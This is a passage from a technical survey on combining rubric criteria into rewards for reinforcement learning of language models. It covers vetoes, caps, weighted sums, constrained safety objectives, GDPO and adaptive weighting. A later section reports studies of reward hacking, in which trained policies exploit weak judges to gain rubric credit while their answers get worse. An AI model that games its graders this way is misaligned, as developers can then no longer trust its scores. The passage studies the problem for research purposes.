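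With four general criteria, weighted-sum training lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in creative and other writing. The researchers could not explain the improvement in writing.

### Vetoes and caps

A veto sets the reward to 0 when a response fails an essential criterion. With a veto on safety, response A from the start of this section gets 0 and response B still gets 0.68.

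*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses vetoes to train a model that answers questions about images. Its rubrics label each criterion as essential or additional. A response gets zero reward if it scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. It also gets zero for endless repetition or mixed languages. Otherwise, its reward is the weighted sum of its criterion scores.

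A veto makes sense only if the criteria labeled essential really are essential. In the bicarbonate example from the section on rubrics, the dangerous answer fails the essential criterion about the dose, and the safer answer fails the one about the formula. A veto would give both answers 0, so GRPO would no longer favor the safer one. The weighted sum at least gave the safer answer a higher score.

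Vetoes also depend on an accurate judge. If a judge wrongly fails each of three essential criteria 5% of the time, independently, a good response loses its whole reward 14% of the time. With a 20% error rate, this rises to 49%. Yu and colleagues reduce such errors by having a program check answers where possible and by training their judge, which scored 95.0% of criteria correctly. But when responses were designed to fool the judge, it wrongly gave credit in 18.0% of cases, and a failure that the judge misses doesn't trigger a veto.

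Their version also stretches the scores on each criterion before applying the veto, to exaggerate differences within the group. Suppose scores on two essential criteria range from 0.9 to 1.0, all above the pass threshold. A response with 0.9 on both is rescaled to 0.5 on both. That counts as only partly meeting them, so the response earns nothing, though it could keep its reward in a weaker group.

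On three sets of training data, their method beat training on final answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points, averaged over 15 benchmarks. The method also added rubrics, program checks and rescaling, so this comparison doesn't isolate the veto's effect.

A veto can also apply to only one part of the reward. In RUBAS, when an agent violates a non-negotiable criterion, Loye and colleagues give a penalty score only to the dimension containing that criterion.

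A gentler method is to cap the score. In *SaFeR-VLM* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a judge rates a model's reasoning and its answer from 1 to 10, using weighted sums of narrower scores. If the response describes something that isn't in the image, neither rating can exceed 4. A contradiction limits the reasoning to 3 and the answer to 4. With either fault, answers that would have earned 9 or 6 get 4, but one that would have earned 3 still gets 3, so the policy still has a reason to improve a very poor answer.

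A cap still allows compensation, because an answer capped at 4 beats a fault-free answer rated 3. The cap works only if most fault-free answers score above it. For safety, Yi and colleagues use a stricter rule that requires the policy to explain what was wrong with an unsafe response and write a new one for the judge to score. Their 3-billion-parameter model's average score across six safety benchmarks rose from 35.8 to 70.2, but they did not test the caps separately.

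### Credit that depends on another criterion

Sometimes one criterion matters only if the response meets another. Explaining a dose deserves little credit if the dose is wrong, and a penalty for omitting a medical caution makes sense only if the response gives medical advice. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents these dependencies as a graph, which a language model builds for each rubric before training. An arrow runs from each condition, or parent, to the criterion that depends on it.

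A judge first gives every criterion a probability pᵢ that the response meets it. The method, GEAR, then lowers the probability if the parents are unlikely to hold:

qᵢ = pᵢ · Πⱼ (qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ) · λⱼ)

The product covers the parents of criterion i, and λⱼ is the share of credit criterion i keeps if parent j fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the criterion doesn't apply without its parent. The reward is the usual weighted sum with qᵢ in place of pᵢ.

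Suppose the dose is correct with probability 0.1 and the explanation is good with probability 0.9. If the dose is a strong prerequisite, the explanation's probability becomes 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.25. A plain sum would use 0.9, and a strict rule would use 0.

Lv and colleagues trained two policies with each kind of reward and tested them on medical, writing and legal benchmarks.

| Average score | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
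|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Strict rule: no credit if a parent fails | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Weighted sum, with conditions written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The strict rule did worse than ignoring the links between criteria. Lv and colleagues suspect that it removed deserved credit whenever the judge misjudged a parent criterion. Writing the conditions into the criteria while keeping the ordinary sum produced just over half of GEAR's gain, so part of the problem was how the criteria were worded.

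GEAR relies on a correct graph. On HealthBench, a graph with randomly rearranged arrows scored 55.8, slightly below the plain sum's 56.7. Two people checked 180 arrows in the real graphs and found 91.7% valid, but did not check how many arrows were missing. GEAR also removes some credit that responses deserve. When human annotators had confirmed that the condition held, it kept 65% of the dependent credit, compared with 23% for the strict rule. It also can't express alternatives, such as a rule that either of two treatments is acceptable, because a parent can only reduce credit. Criteria with no arrow between them can still compensate for each other.

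### The case for the plain sum

A weighted sum gives partial credit, which helps a policy that can't yet write a perfect answer. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria and the policy meets each one 70% of the time, independently. Only 2.8% of responses meet all ten, so if the reward requires all ten, about 80% of groups of eight responses contain no success, and the policy learns nothing from them. Under a sum, the rewards in a group would almost always differ. In the ProRubric experiments, when the whole rubric formed a single group of criteria, all responses received the same reward in about two thirds of response groups. That version also had lower coverage than the one with several groups of criteria.

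The sum also limits the effect of a single wrong verdict. With ten equally weighted criteria, one mistake changes the reward by 0.1, while a mistaken veto can change it from 1 to 0. Adding the judge's continuous scores instead of yes/no verdicts makes the signal even smoother. Fan and colleagues' clipping method keeps most of this benefit while limiting how far one criterion can compensate for others.

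Compensation can also suit a task. On ResearchQA, where a good answer covers many findings from the literature, the weighted sum scored 62.9 and ProRubric 61.1. A reader of a survey of research methods loses little if it leaves out one minor method but includes another.

### Which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

A common mathematical objection to weighted sums is that some reasonable compromises never get the highest total score, whatever the weights. Suppose a policy can give one of three responses to a prompt.

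| Response | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | 1 |
| Cautious answer | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With a weight of w on helpfulness and 1 − w on safety, the full answer gets a reward of w, the refusal gets 1 − w, and the cautious answer always gets 0.45. At least one of the first two rewards is always 0.5 or more, so the cautious answer never gets the highest reward. Yet it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other option is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one.

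*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) confirms that weighted sums can miss Pareto optimal policies if a policy must always make the same choice in the same situation. But language models usually sample their responses at random. A policy that gives the full answer half the time and refuses half the time averages 0.5 on both criteria, compared with 0.45 for the cautious answer, so always giving the cautious answer is no longer Pareto optimal when policies can mix responses.

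In general, when policies can be mixed, the achievable average scores form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. Every Pareto optimal policy then has the highest weighted sum for some set of weights, so the usual objection that weighted sums miss some of these policies doesn't apply.

The result concerns averages, though, and the mixed policy gives an unsafe answer half the time. A hospital would surely prefer the cautious answer every time. If each response has to be acceptable, a high score on one criterion must not make up for a low score on another in the same response. One way to prevent this is to use the lower of the two scores as the reward. The cautious answer then earns 0.45, and the other two earn 0.

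Weights also give poor control over the result. In the example, a weight of 0.51 on helpfulness makes the full answer best every time, and 0.49 makes refusal best every time. At exactly 0.5 every mixture of the two is equally good, so no weight makes a 70–30 mixture better than all others. A KL penalty makes the change more gradual because it keeps the policy close to its starting point.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* recommends Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

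maxᵢ wᵢ (Vᵢ* − Vᵢ)

Here Vᵢ is the policy's average score on criterion i, and Vᵢ* is the best achievable average. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, the two shortfalls balance when the policy gives the full answer 70% of the time. The weights now determine the mixture, but 70% of the responses are still unsafe.

### Safety as a constraint

Another approach is to set a limit on harm and maximise helpfulness within it. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators compare responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and label each response as safe or unsafe. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harmlessness comparisons and safety labels. The cost C is above zero for a harmful response and below zero for a harmless one.

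They wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero, but that is hard to guarantee in reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

maximise E[R_help] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

E stands for the average over prompts and responses, and raising d makes the limit stricter. The training objective attaches a weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, to the constraint:

E[R_help] − λ (E[C] + d)

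Training alternates between improving the policy and adjusting λ, which rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. At any moment the policy is still training on a weighted sum, R_help − λC, but nobody has to guess the weight in advance.

Changing the weight during training can also lead the policy to a mixture of responses that a fixed weight can't select. In the example above, suppose average safety has to be at least 0.5. The full answer and the refusal score equally when λ is 1. If the policy becomes too unsafe, λ rises above 1 and refusals score higher. If it becomes safer than necessary, λ falls below 1 and full answers score higher. These adjustments can keep the policy close to an even mixture.

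Dai and colleagues applied the method to the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca in three rounds, and human evaluators found the final model both more helpful and less harmful than the original. The researchers also report that the method balanced the two aims better than fixed weights did.

Limiting the average cost lets harmless responses offset harmful ones. Four responses with costs of −1, −1, −1 and +3 average zero, so they satisfy the constraint when d is 0, even though one is very harmful. The method also depends on an accurate cost model, since training can exploit its errors like those of any other reward model.

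Later methods try to strengthen the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained policy stays within the limit, and uses a statistical procedure to guarantee this with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of a moving multiplier. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also describes RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. This should make it harder for many harmless responses to offset a few very harmful ones.

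## Training a model on the combined score

Ranking existing responses by the combined score doesn't change the responses, whatever the weights are. In reinforcement learning, however, the policy writes new responses after every update, so it can shift towards whichever criteria are easiest to score well on. The spreads and correlations of the criterion scores that the developer measured before training then no longer hold.

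A simple mathematical model of an update multiplies each response's probability by e^(ηR), where R is the aggregate and η a step size, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, show that a small step of this kind changes the average score on criterion i by about

Δsᵢ ≈ η · Cov(sᵢ, R)

The covariance between a criterion's score and the total score is computed over the policy's own responses to each prompt, then averaged over prompts. A criterion improves if responses with higher totals tend to score higher on it, and declines if they tend to score lower.

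The same covariance appears in the effective weight. The total reward rises by about η · Var(R), and criterion i contributes wᵢ · η · Cov(sᵢ, R) of that rise, so its effective weight is also its share of the initial gain in reward.

That share can change quickly. Suppose the weights are 0.4 for correctness, 0.3 for conciseness and 0.3 for clarity, and the policy can answer a hard question in three ways. A rambling answer earns 0.4 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, while a short, clear answer that is wrong earns 0.6. The table applies the model above, where t is the total amount of training.

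| t | Rambling, correct | Short, clear, wrong | Rambling, wrong | Average reward | Correlation of correctness with conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.18 | −0.22 |
| 4 | 47% | 35% | 19% | 0.39 | −0.68 |
| 10 | 29% | 70% | 1% | 0.54 | −0.98 |
| 20 | 5% | 95% | 0% | 0.59 | −1.00 |

Correctness improves at first because the rambling wrong answers disappear. Once the average reward passes 0.4, a rambling correct answer scores below average, and correctness falls even though it has the largest weight. A short, clear, correct answer would earn 1.0, but the policy can learn to write one only if it sometimes produces one.

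### One criterion falls while the total rises

Lu and Jiang looked for this pattern, which they call cross-objective interference, in real training. They count a run as showing it if one objective improves while another falls from its peak by more than 15% of its range and by more than the noise. They trained small open models on mathematics, code, safety, summaries and instruction following, with two or three rewards for each task. They compared their own method of combining the rewards with nine existing ones.

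On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the rewards were accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Interference appeared in 19 of 30 runs, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. With a plain weighted sum on a programming task, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 56.5% to 42.4% as the average program shrank from 73 tokens to 19. When summaries of news articles shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, their faithfulness score rose and their coverage of the article fell from 0.241 to 0.054, because such short summaries include little of the article and make few claims that could contradict it.

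Instability in reinforcement learning can also lower accuracy, so Lu and Jiang trained the same model on accuracy alone. It finished at 53.5% accuracy, compared with 35.9% when it trained on all three rewards. Most of the loss therefore came from combining the rewards.

Covariance explains only some of the declines. On an instruction-following test, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the total on 42% of prompts and fell slightly, while compliance with the instructions rose. But on MATH-500, accuracy fell from about 50% to 36% even though its covariance was almost never negative. Lu and Jiang reply that the law applies only to a single update, which isn't fully convincing because they measured the covariance throughout training. The mismatch may also arise because the model of an update adjusts each response separately, whereas a real network that learns to shorten one answer tends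 to shorten others too.

The base model also matters. Eighteen of the 19 cases came from two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B, only the plain weighted sum caused interference.

Their remedy, COVER, raises a criterion's weight when its covariance with the training signal is too low. It keeps a running average c̄ᵢ of the covariance and updates the weight by

log wᵢ ← log wᵢ + α · max(0, cᵢ* − c̄ᵢ)

where cᵢ* is a target and α a step size. The rule never lowers a weight, though a criterion's share of the total shrinks when another weight rises.

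On MATH-500, the best target raised final accuracy from 35.8% to 43.5% and lowered conciseness from 0.959 to 0.859. That target was too high for the covariance to reach, so COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step, up to 74% of the total. A target within the covariance's normal range gave no improvement. The gain may therefore come mostly from a steadily rising accuracy weight, which a developer could schedule without measuring covariance. COVER also failed to stop the summaries from collapsing.

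### What GRPO does to a sum

Most of those runs used an algorithm other than GRPO, but GRPO produced interference in 21 of 30 runs. GRPO also loses some information about the criteria when it normalises the sum of their scores.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, illustrates this with two yes/no criteria and two responses per prompt. GRPO turns totals of 0 and 1 into −0.71 and 0.71. Totals of 0 and 2 give the same values, because the standard deviation doubles along with the difference. A response that meets both criteria therefore gets no more reinforcement than a response that meets only one.

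GRPO loses less information when the group is larger. It normalizes totals of 0, 0, 1 and 2 to −0.78, −0.78, 0.26 and 1.31, so the response that meets both criteria gets a higher advantage than the one that meets only one. But it still doesn't preserve whether totals vary more in one group than in another.

For the same reason, GRPO can cancel the effect of a reward's weight. When one reward supplies nearly all the spread in the combined score, multiplying its weight by ten also multiplies the standard deviation by about ten, so the normalised values barely change. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes agents that received an extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. Changing that reward's weight tenfold produced no trend in the size of the normalised values, and training collapsed at every setting.

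### Normalising each criterion separately

GDPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, normalises each criterion within the group before adding:

A = Σᵢ wᵢ · (sᵢ − mean(sᵢ)) / std(sᵢ)

It then normalises A across the whole batch of prompts. Before that step, the two responses in the example now get −0.71 and 0.71 if the better one meets one more criterion than the other, and −1.41 and 1.41 if it meets two more.

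GDPO still leaves three responses tied if two meet only the first criterion, one meets only the second, and the criteria have equal weights. Each response's two normalised scores are exact opposites and cancel, so the policy gets no signal, although Liu and colleagues suggest that GDPO can distinguish these responses.

GDPO was tested on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives results on AIME, a hard competition test.

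| Policy | Accuracy: untrained | GRPO | GDPO | Over 4,000 tokens: untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

On AIME, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO but less accurate than the untrained model, because the trained policies stopped producing long reasoning. Across five mathematics tests and three policies, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of 15 comparisons and less accurate in four. It produced fewer over-length answers in all 15.

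In a second experiment, policies learned to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and formatted 80.7% of its responses correctly, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% under GRPO. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation would also distinguish totals of 1 and 2, but a policy trained that way never learned the format, scoring 0% on it.

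The correctness reward runs from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so normalising them separately also gives format more influence. The tool results therefore don't show that preserving distinctions caused the gain.

With GDPO, the policy still learns the easy criterion, length, first. In the mathematics experiment, both methods reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness dipped. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the 7-billion-parameter policy exceeded the limit, but lowering it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

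Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model, though 12.3% of answers now exceeded the limit. GRPO reached 53.3%, with 29.2% over the limit. Once the model could no longer earn the easy length reward without answering correctly, lowering that reward's weight had a steadier effect, so the weights became useful again.

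### When a criterion barely varies

GDPO has the rescaling problem described earlier, because dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies noise. In this invented group of four responses, correctness varies a lot and coherence barely does.

| Response | Correctness | Coherence | GRPO on the sum | GDPO, before batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.94 | 1.34 | −0.07 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
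| C | 0.4 | 0.95 | −0.46 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.96 | −1.34 | 0.07 |

GDPO ranks the most correct response slightly below the least correct one, because a difference of 0.02 in coherence outweighs a difference of 0.6 in correctness. A judge could easily produce the 0.02 difference by chance.

If a share p of the group meets a yes/no criterion, the normalised gap between meeting it and failing it is 1/√(p(1 − p)). The gap is 2 if half the responses pass and 4.1 if 15 of 16 do, so one mistaken verdict on an easy criterion can greatly lower a response's score.

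*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that in GRPO, with other factors equal, a lower bound on the squared error of the policy update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. Halving the standard deviation therefore quadruples the bound. GDPO divides by the standard deviation separately for each criterion.

Many implementations add a small constant ε to the standard deviation to prevent division by zero. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) also relies on ε when a criterion is nearly constant. But *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* gives a common default of 0.000001, and the standard deviation of coherence in the table is about 0.007, so adding ε would have almost no effect.

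GRPO has the opposite weakness. If the scores on different criteria offset each other, their sum may barely vary even when each score varies a lot, and GRPO then amplifies the noise in the sum. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* gives this as one reason for using GDPO.

Some developers have had no success with GDPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026) lists four variants, none of which beat a baseline that rewarded other criteria only after correctness. It attributes this to separate normalisation, which diluted the correctness signal. The evidence is weak, since one variant crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, but it matches the example above. Fan and colleagues also found that equalising criteria made rankings worse. Their Dual-Center Clipping avoids this problem by limiting large differences without enlarging small ones.

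### Weights that follow the policy's progress

A developer can also reduce the weight on a criterion as the policy masters it. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, do this separately for each prompt. The policy writes eight responses, and a judge compares them in pairs, scoring each criterion from 0 to 10. The method first computes rewards with the stated weights. It then averages the scores on each criterion, counting higher-reward responses more, and divides by 10 to get a saturation Pᵢ between 0 and 1. The new weight is

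wᵢ′ ∝ wᵢ · (1 − Pᵢ + ε)^γ

with γ = 2 in the main experiments. The weights are then rescaled to keep their original sum, and the final reward uses them.

Suppose a rubric gives clarity 75% of the weight and role-play (staying in an assigned role) 25%. If clarity has a saturation of 0.95 and role-play 0.5, role-play gets 97% of the new weight. If role-play's saturation then rises to 0.9 while clarity's stays the same, role-play's share falls to 57%. The weights return to the stated three-to-one ratio only when both criteria are equally saturated.

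Huang and colleagues trained three policies and tested them on six benchmarks. The table gives the average scores. "Predicted weights" are importance weights that GPT-4o assigned to the criteria.

| Policy | Equal weights, fixed | Equal weights, adjusted | Predicted weights, fixed | Predicted weights, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.5 | 45.7 | 43.3 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.0 | 60.0 | 58.6 | 60.0 |
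| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 65.5 | 67.9 | 66.4 | 68.9 |

For the smallest policy, the pass rate on criteria that were hard before training was 47.4% with adjusted weights, up from 39.2% with fixed weights, while the rate on easy criteria stayed near 88%. Responses also became about a fifth shorter. When Huang and colleagues calculated the adjusted weights once and then froze them, the average on the four general benchmarks was 46.0, about the same as with fixed weights (46.1), whereas continuous adjustment gave 48.6. The benefit therefore seems to depend on updating the weights as the policy improves.

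The stated weights become little more than a starting point. Huang and colleagues report that equal and predicted weights ended up similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same proportions. But they compared average weights for five groups of criteria, and two lists of five positive numbers often have a high cosine similarity. The two sets of starting weights also led to nearly equal benchmark scores, which is better evidence that the choice between them hardly mattered.

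*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar factor to GDPO in a method called SA-MRPO. It multiplies each criterion's normalised score by wᵢ(1 − Sᵢ)^γ, where Sᵢ is the criterion's average score across the batch as a fraction of its range. If γ is 1 and the batch averages match those in the four-response example, coherence gets a factor of 0.05 and correctness gets 0.5. Response A then gets 0.60 and D gets −0.60, so the policy again learns to prefer the correct answer.

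This reduces noise only near the top of the scale. If every response scores about 0.05 on a very difficult criterion, the factor is 0.95 and the noise keeps almost its full weight. A criterion may also stay unmet because it is impossible or because the judge misreads it, and both methods would keep pushing the policy to meet it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that training may not be able to improve a criterion whose score leaves room for improvement, and that their method does not protect criteria the policy has already mastered.

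In mathematics, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, by up to 5% on AIME. Each result comes from one training run.

Other methods set the weights by variation instead of progress. *DVAO* (2026) gives more weight to rewards that vary more within a group, which suppresses small, noisy differences. Coherence in the example would therefore have little effect, whatever weight the developer had given it. A safety criterion on which the responses rarely differ would also get little weight.

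### Whether rubrics resist reward hacking

Changing the weights can balance the criteria, but the policy may still exploit the judge or the rubric itself. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reasonably argues that splitting a score into several explicit criteria gives a policy less room to exploit it. A response that is merely long or confident would also have to pass specific checks. Gunjal and colleagues found that policies did better with rubrics than with a judge's unaided rating, but they compared final results and did not track whether exploitation grew during training.

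In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science rubrics, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they measured what share, by weight, of the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met were unanimously rejected by three stronger judges.

With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The weak judge often accepted a response that met only part of a criterion, inferred a claim the response never made, or accepted a related topic in place of the exact point.

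A better judge did not solve the problem. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, three strong judge models using the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

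Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics are the cause. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. During training, responses went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind to meeting 42.5%, while the share they met of the second kind fell slightly. This evidence is correlational, and they did not test the explanation by retraining with more criteria of the second kind. The medical policy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, described earlier, also gained coverage while its advice became less appropriate.

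Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found that scores from a stronger judge can rise and then fall during training. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score it on other benchmarks every 20 steps. In medicine, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. In science, the score from Claude fell by about 21 points from its peak. A judge that was always equally strict would not produce such a fall, although its errors could still change as the responses changed.

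Yang and colleagues point out that earlier researchers found the same rise and fall when they trained policies on learned single-score reward models. So rubrics don't prevent reward hacking. It is still unknown whether they reduce or delay it, because none of these experiments included a matching policy trained on a single-score reward model to compare how far each one declined.

Rubric Dropout tries to slow the decline by removing a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. All responses to a prompt face the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. The weights change at every step, but before GRPO's normalisation they keep their stated proportions on average. If each criterion has a chance f of being dropped, the variance that this adds to a response's signal is

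f(1 − f) · Σₖ wₖ² δₖ²

where δₖ is the response's lead over the group average on criterion k. A response that leads by a lot on one heavily weighted criterion therefore gets a noisier signal than one with the same total lead spread over many criteria. Yang and colleagues hope that this makes tricks aimed at a single criterion harder to learn.

Dropping half the criteria raised Claude's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. Peak scores were about the same in medicine and slightly higher in science, so the method mostly reduced the later decline. It works less well when criteria are duplicated. If three criteria cover the same requirement, dropping each one independently half the time removes the requirement only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the results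 further.

Yang and colleagues found that giving more weight to criteria on which responses differ lowered scores. POW3R, a method from *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* that weights criteria this way, averaged 27.0% late in training in medicine, compared with 28.2% for fixed weights. But in a test by Yazdani and colleagues, POW3R earned 74.7% of the available rubric points, 0.9 percentage points more than the ordinary sum. The policies and data differed, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Yazdani and colleagues also measured success on the rubrics, whereas Yang and colleagues used other benchmarks and a stronger judge. A policy that had learned to exploit its training judge would lose its advantage on those measures.

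## What the criterion scores do and do not explain

When a policy starts writing worse responses, a developer can look at the criterion scores to see which criteria raised the reward. As shown earlier, the gap between two weighted sums splits exactly into one contribution per criterion. This exact split is not evidence, however, that the output named "correctness" measures correctness.

### An exact split of the total

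In the invented pair scored earlier with NVIDIA's 340B weights, A led by 0.497. Correctness supplied 74% of that lead, verbosity 66%, coherence 19%, helpfulness −12% and complexity −47%. The last four add up to only 26% because helpfulness and complexity offset most of what verbosity and coherence added, so the 74% figure doesn't mean that the other criteria had little effect.

Percentages of a single response's total are even less meaningful, because they depend on where the scale starts. Complexity makes up 13% of A's total of 5.448. If the annotators had numbered the same five levels from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 4, complexity would make up 17%, although A and its lead over B would be unchanged. So attributing 40% of a response's score to helpfulness and 60% to length makes sense only relative to another response.

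The split also depends on which outputs the model has. Correctness and helpfulness together give A a lead of 0.310, made up of 0.370 from correctness and −0.060 from helpfulness. But the same part of the weighted sum can be written with other outputs:

w_c·c + w_h·h = (w_c + w_h)·(c + h)/2 + (w_c − w_h)·(c − h)/2

Here c and h are the two scores. A model that returned their average and half their difference would also give A 0.310, with 0.156 from the average and 0.154 from the half-difference. Both splits add up to exactly 0.310, so the arithmetic is no reason to prefer either.

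The criterion names don't affect how the reward is calculated. If a programmer swapped the labels "correctness" and "verbosity" but left the weights attached to the same outputs, every total and ranking would stay the same. The contributions would still add up to the total, but an explanation based on them would be wrong, because it would credit verbosity with correctness's contribution and vice versa.

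### ArmoRM and the word "beautiful"

The demonstration that Wang, Xiong and colleagues published with ArmoRM shows how odd a correct split can look. The prompt is the request for synonyms mentioned earlier. Their code multiplies the 19 criterion scores by the coefficients for this prompt, checks that the sum matches the model's total to within 0.001, and prints the three largest coefficients:

| Criterion | Coefficient |
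|---|---|
| Code complexity | 0.199 |
| Verbosity | −0.109 |
| Instruction following (UltraFeedback) | 0.079 |

For a question about vocabulary, the code complexity criterion gets nearly four times the average gate weight of 1/19 (0.053), though nobody would expect it to matter there.

A criterion's contribution to the total is its coefficient multiplied by its score. Verbosity has a score of 0.36 on the model's internal scale, so it lowers the total by about 0.04. The demonstration doesn't print the code complexity score, so that criterion's contribution could be large or small. The demonstration also scores only one response, so there is no difference in reward between responses to explain.

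The large coefficient has several possible explanations. The gate's training loss did not reward choosing criteria that suit the topic. The code complexity head was trained only on programming answers, but its score may track something people like in lists of synonyms. That score may also correlate so strongly with other scores that moving the weight to them would barely change the rankings. Or the gate may have weighted the criteria badly for this prompt.

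If two lists of synonyms differ by 0.1 on this output and match on the other 18, their totals differ by 0.02. The coefficient doesn't show that ArmoRM has detected any code, or that people who ask for synonyms want complexity.

### When the scores move together

Correlations between criterion scores make explanations based on them harder to interpret, but correlation alone doesn't show that a model has confused its criteria. As *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* points out, better responses tend to be better in several ways at once. Attribute heads also use the same internal state, so an error in that state can affect all their scores.

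Criteria can overlap and still be worth scoring separately. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) scored 210 attempts at consulting tasks on five criteria. Scores for data integrity and correct execution had a correlation of 0.74, and the five criteria seemed to reflect only two or three underlying qualities. Even so, each criterion added some information to the decision to accept or reject an attempt.

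When criteria are correlated, readers can't use a criterion's contribution to predict how revising a response would change the gap between two responses. If correctness supplies 0.37 of A's lead, correcting B's mistake wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap by 0.37, because the correction would probably also raise B's helpfulness score and might change its length.

With implicit aggregation, where the judge gives the overall verdict itself, the criterion scores can look like the reasons for the verdict but explain little of it. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) examined judges that gave both criterion scores and an overall verdict on Arena-Hard Auto, a chatbot benchmark. Correlations between criteria exceeded 0.93. For one judge, DeepSeek-R1-32B, the criterion scores explained less than 10% of the variation in its overall verdicts.

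### Whether the information is in the model

An output can measure correctness only if the network has some information about correctness. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, tested for this kind of information with the benchmark MRMBench. They froze each reward model, trained a new classifier on its final internal state, and measured how well the classifier predicted human labels for six criteria. The labels for harmlessness came from a safety dataset and the others from HelpSteer. The benchmark's easy version has two labels per criterion and its hard version has three.

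The table gives accuracy on the easy version for three of the reward models and for a baseline built on the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 90.9 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 69.9 | 91.1 | 82.2 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA-3 | 83.2 | 66.0 | 69.8 | 68.8 | 90.8 | 79.5 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 54.5 | 71.7 | 74.5 | 72.5 | 90.9 | 82.2 |
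| Llama-3-8B baseline | 77.1 | 63.2 | 61.8 | 62.8 | 87.6 | 78.3 |

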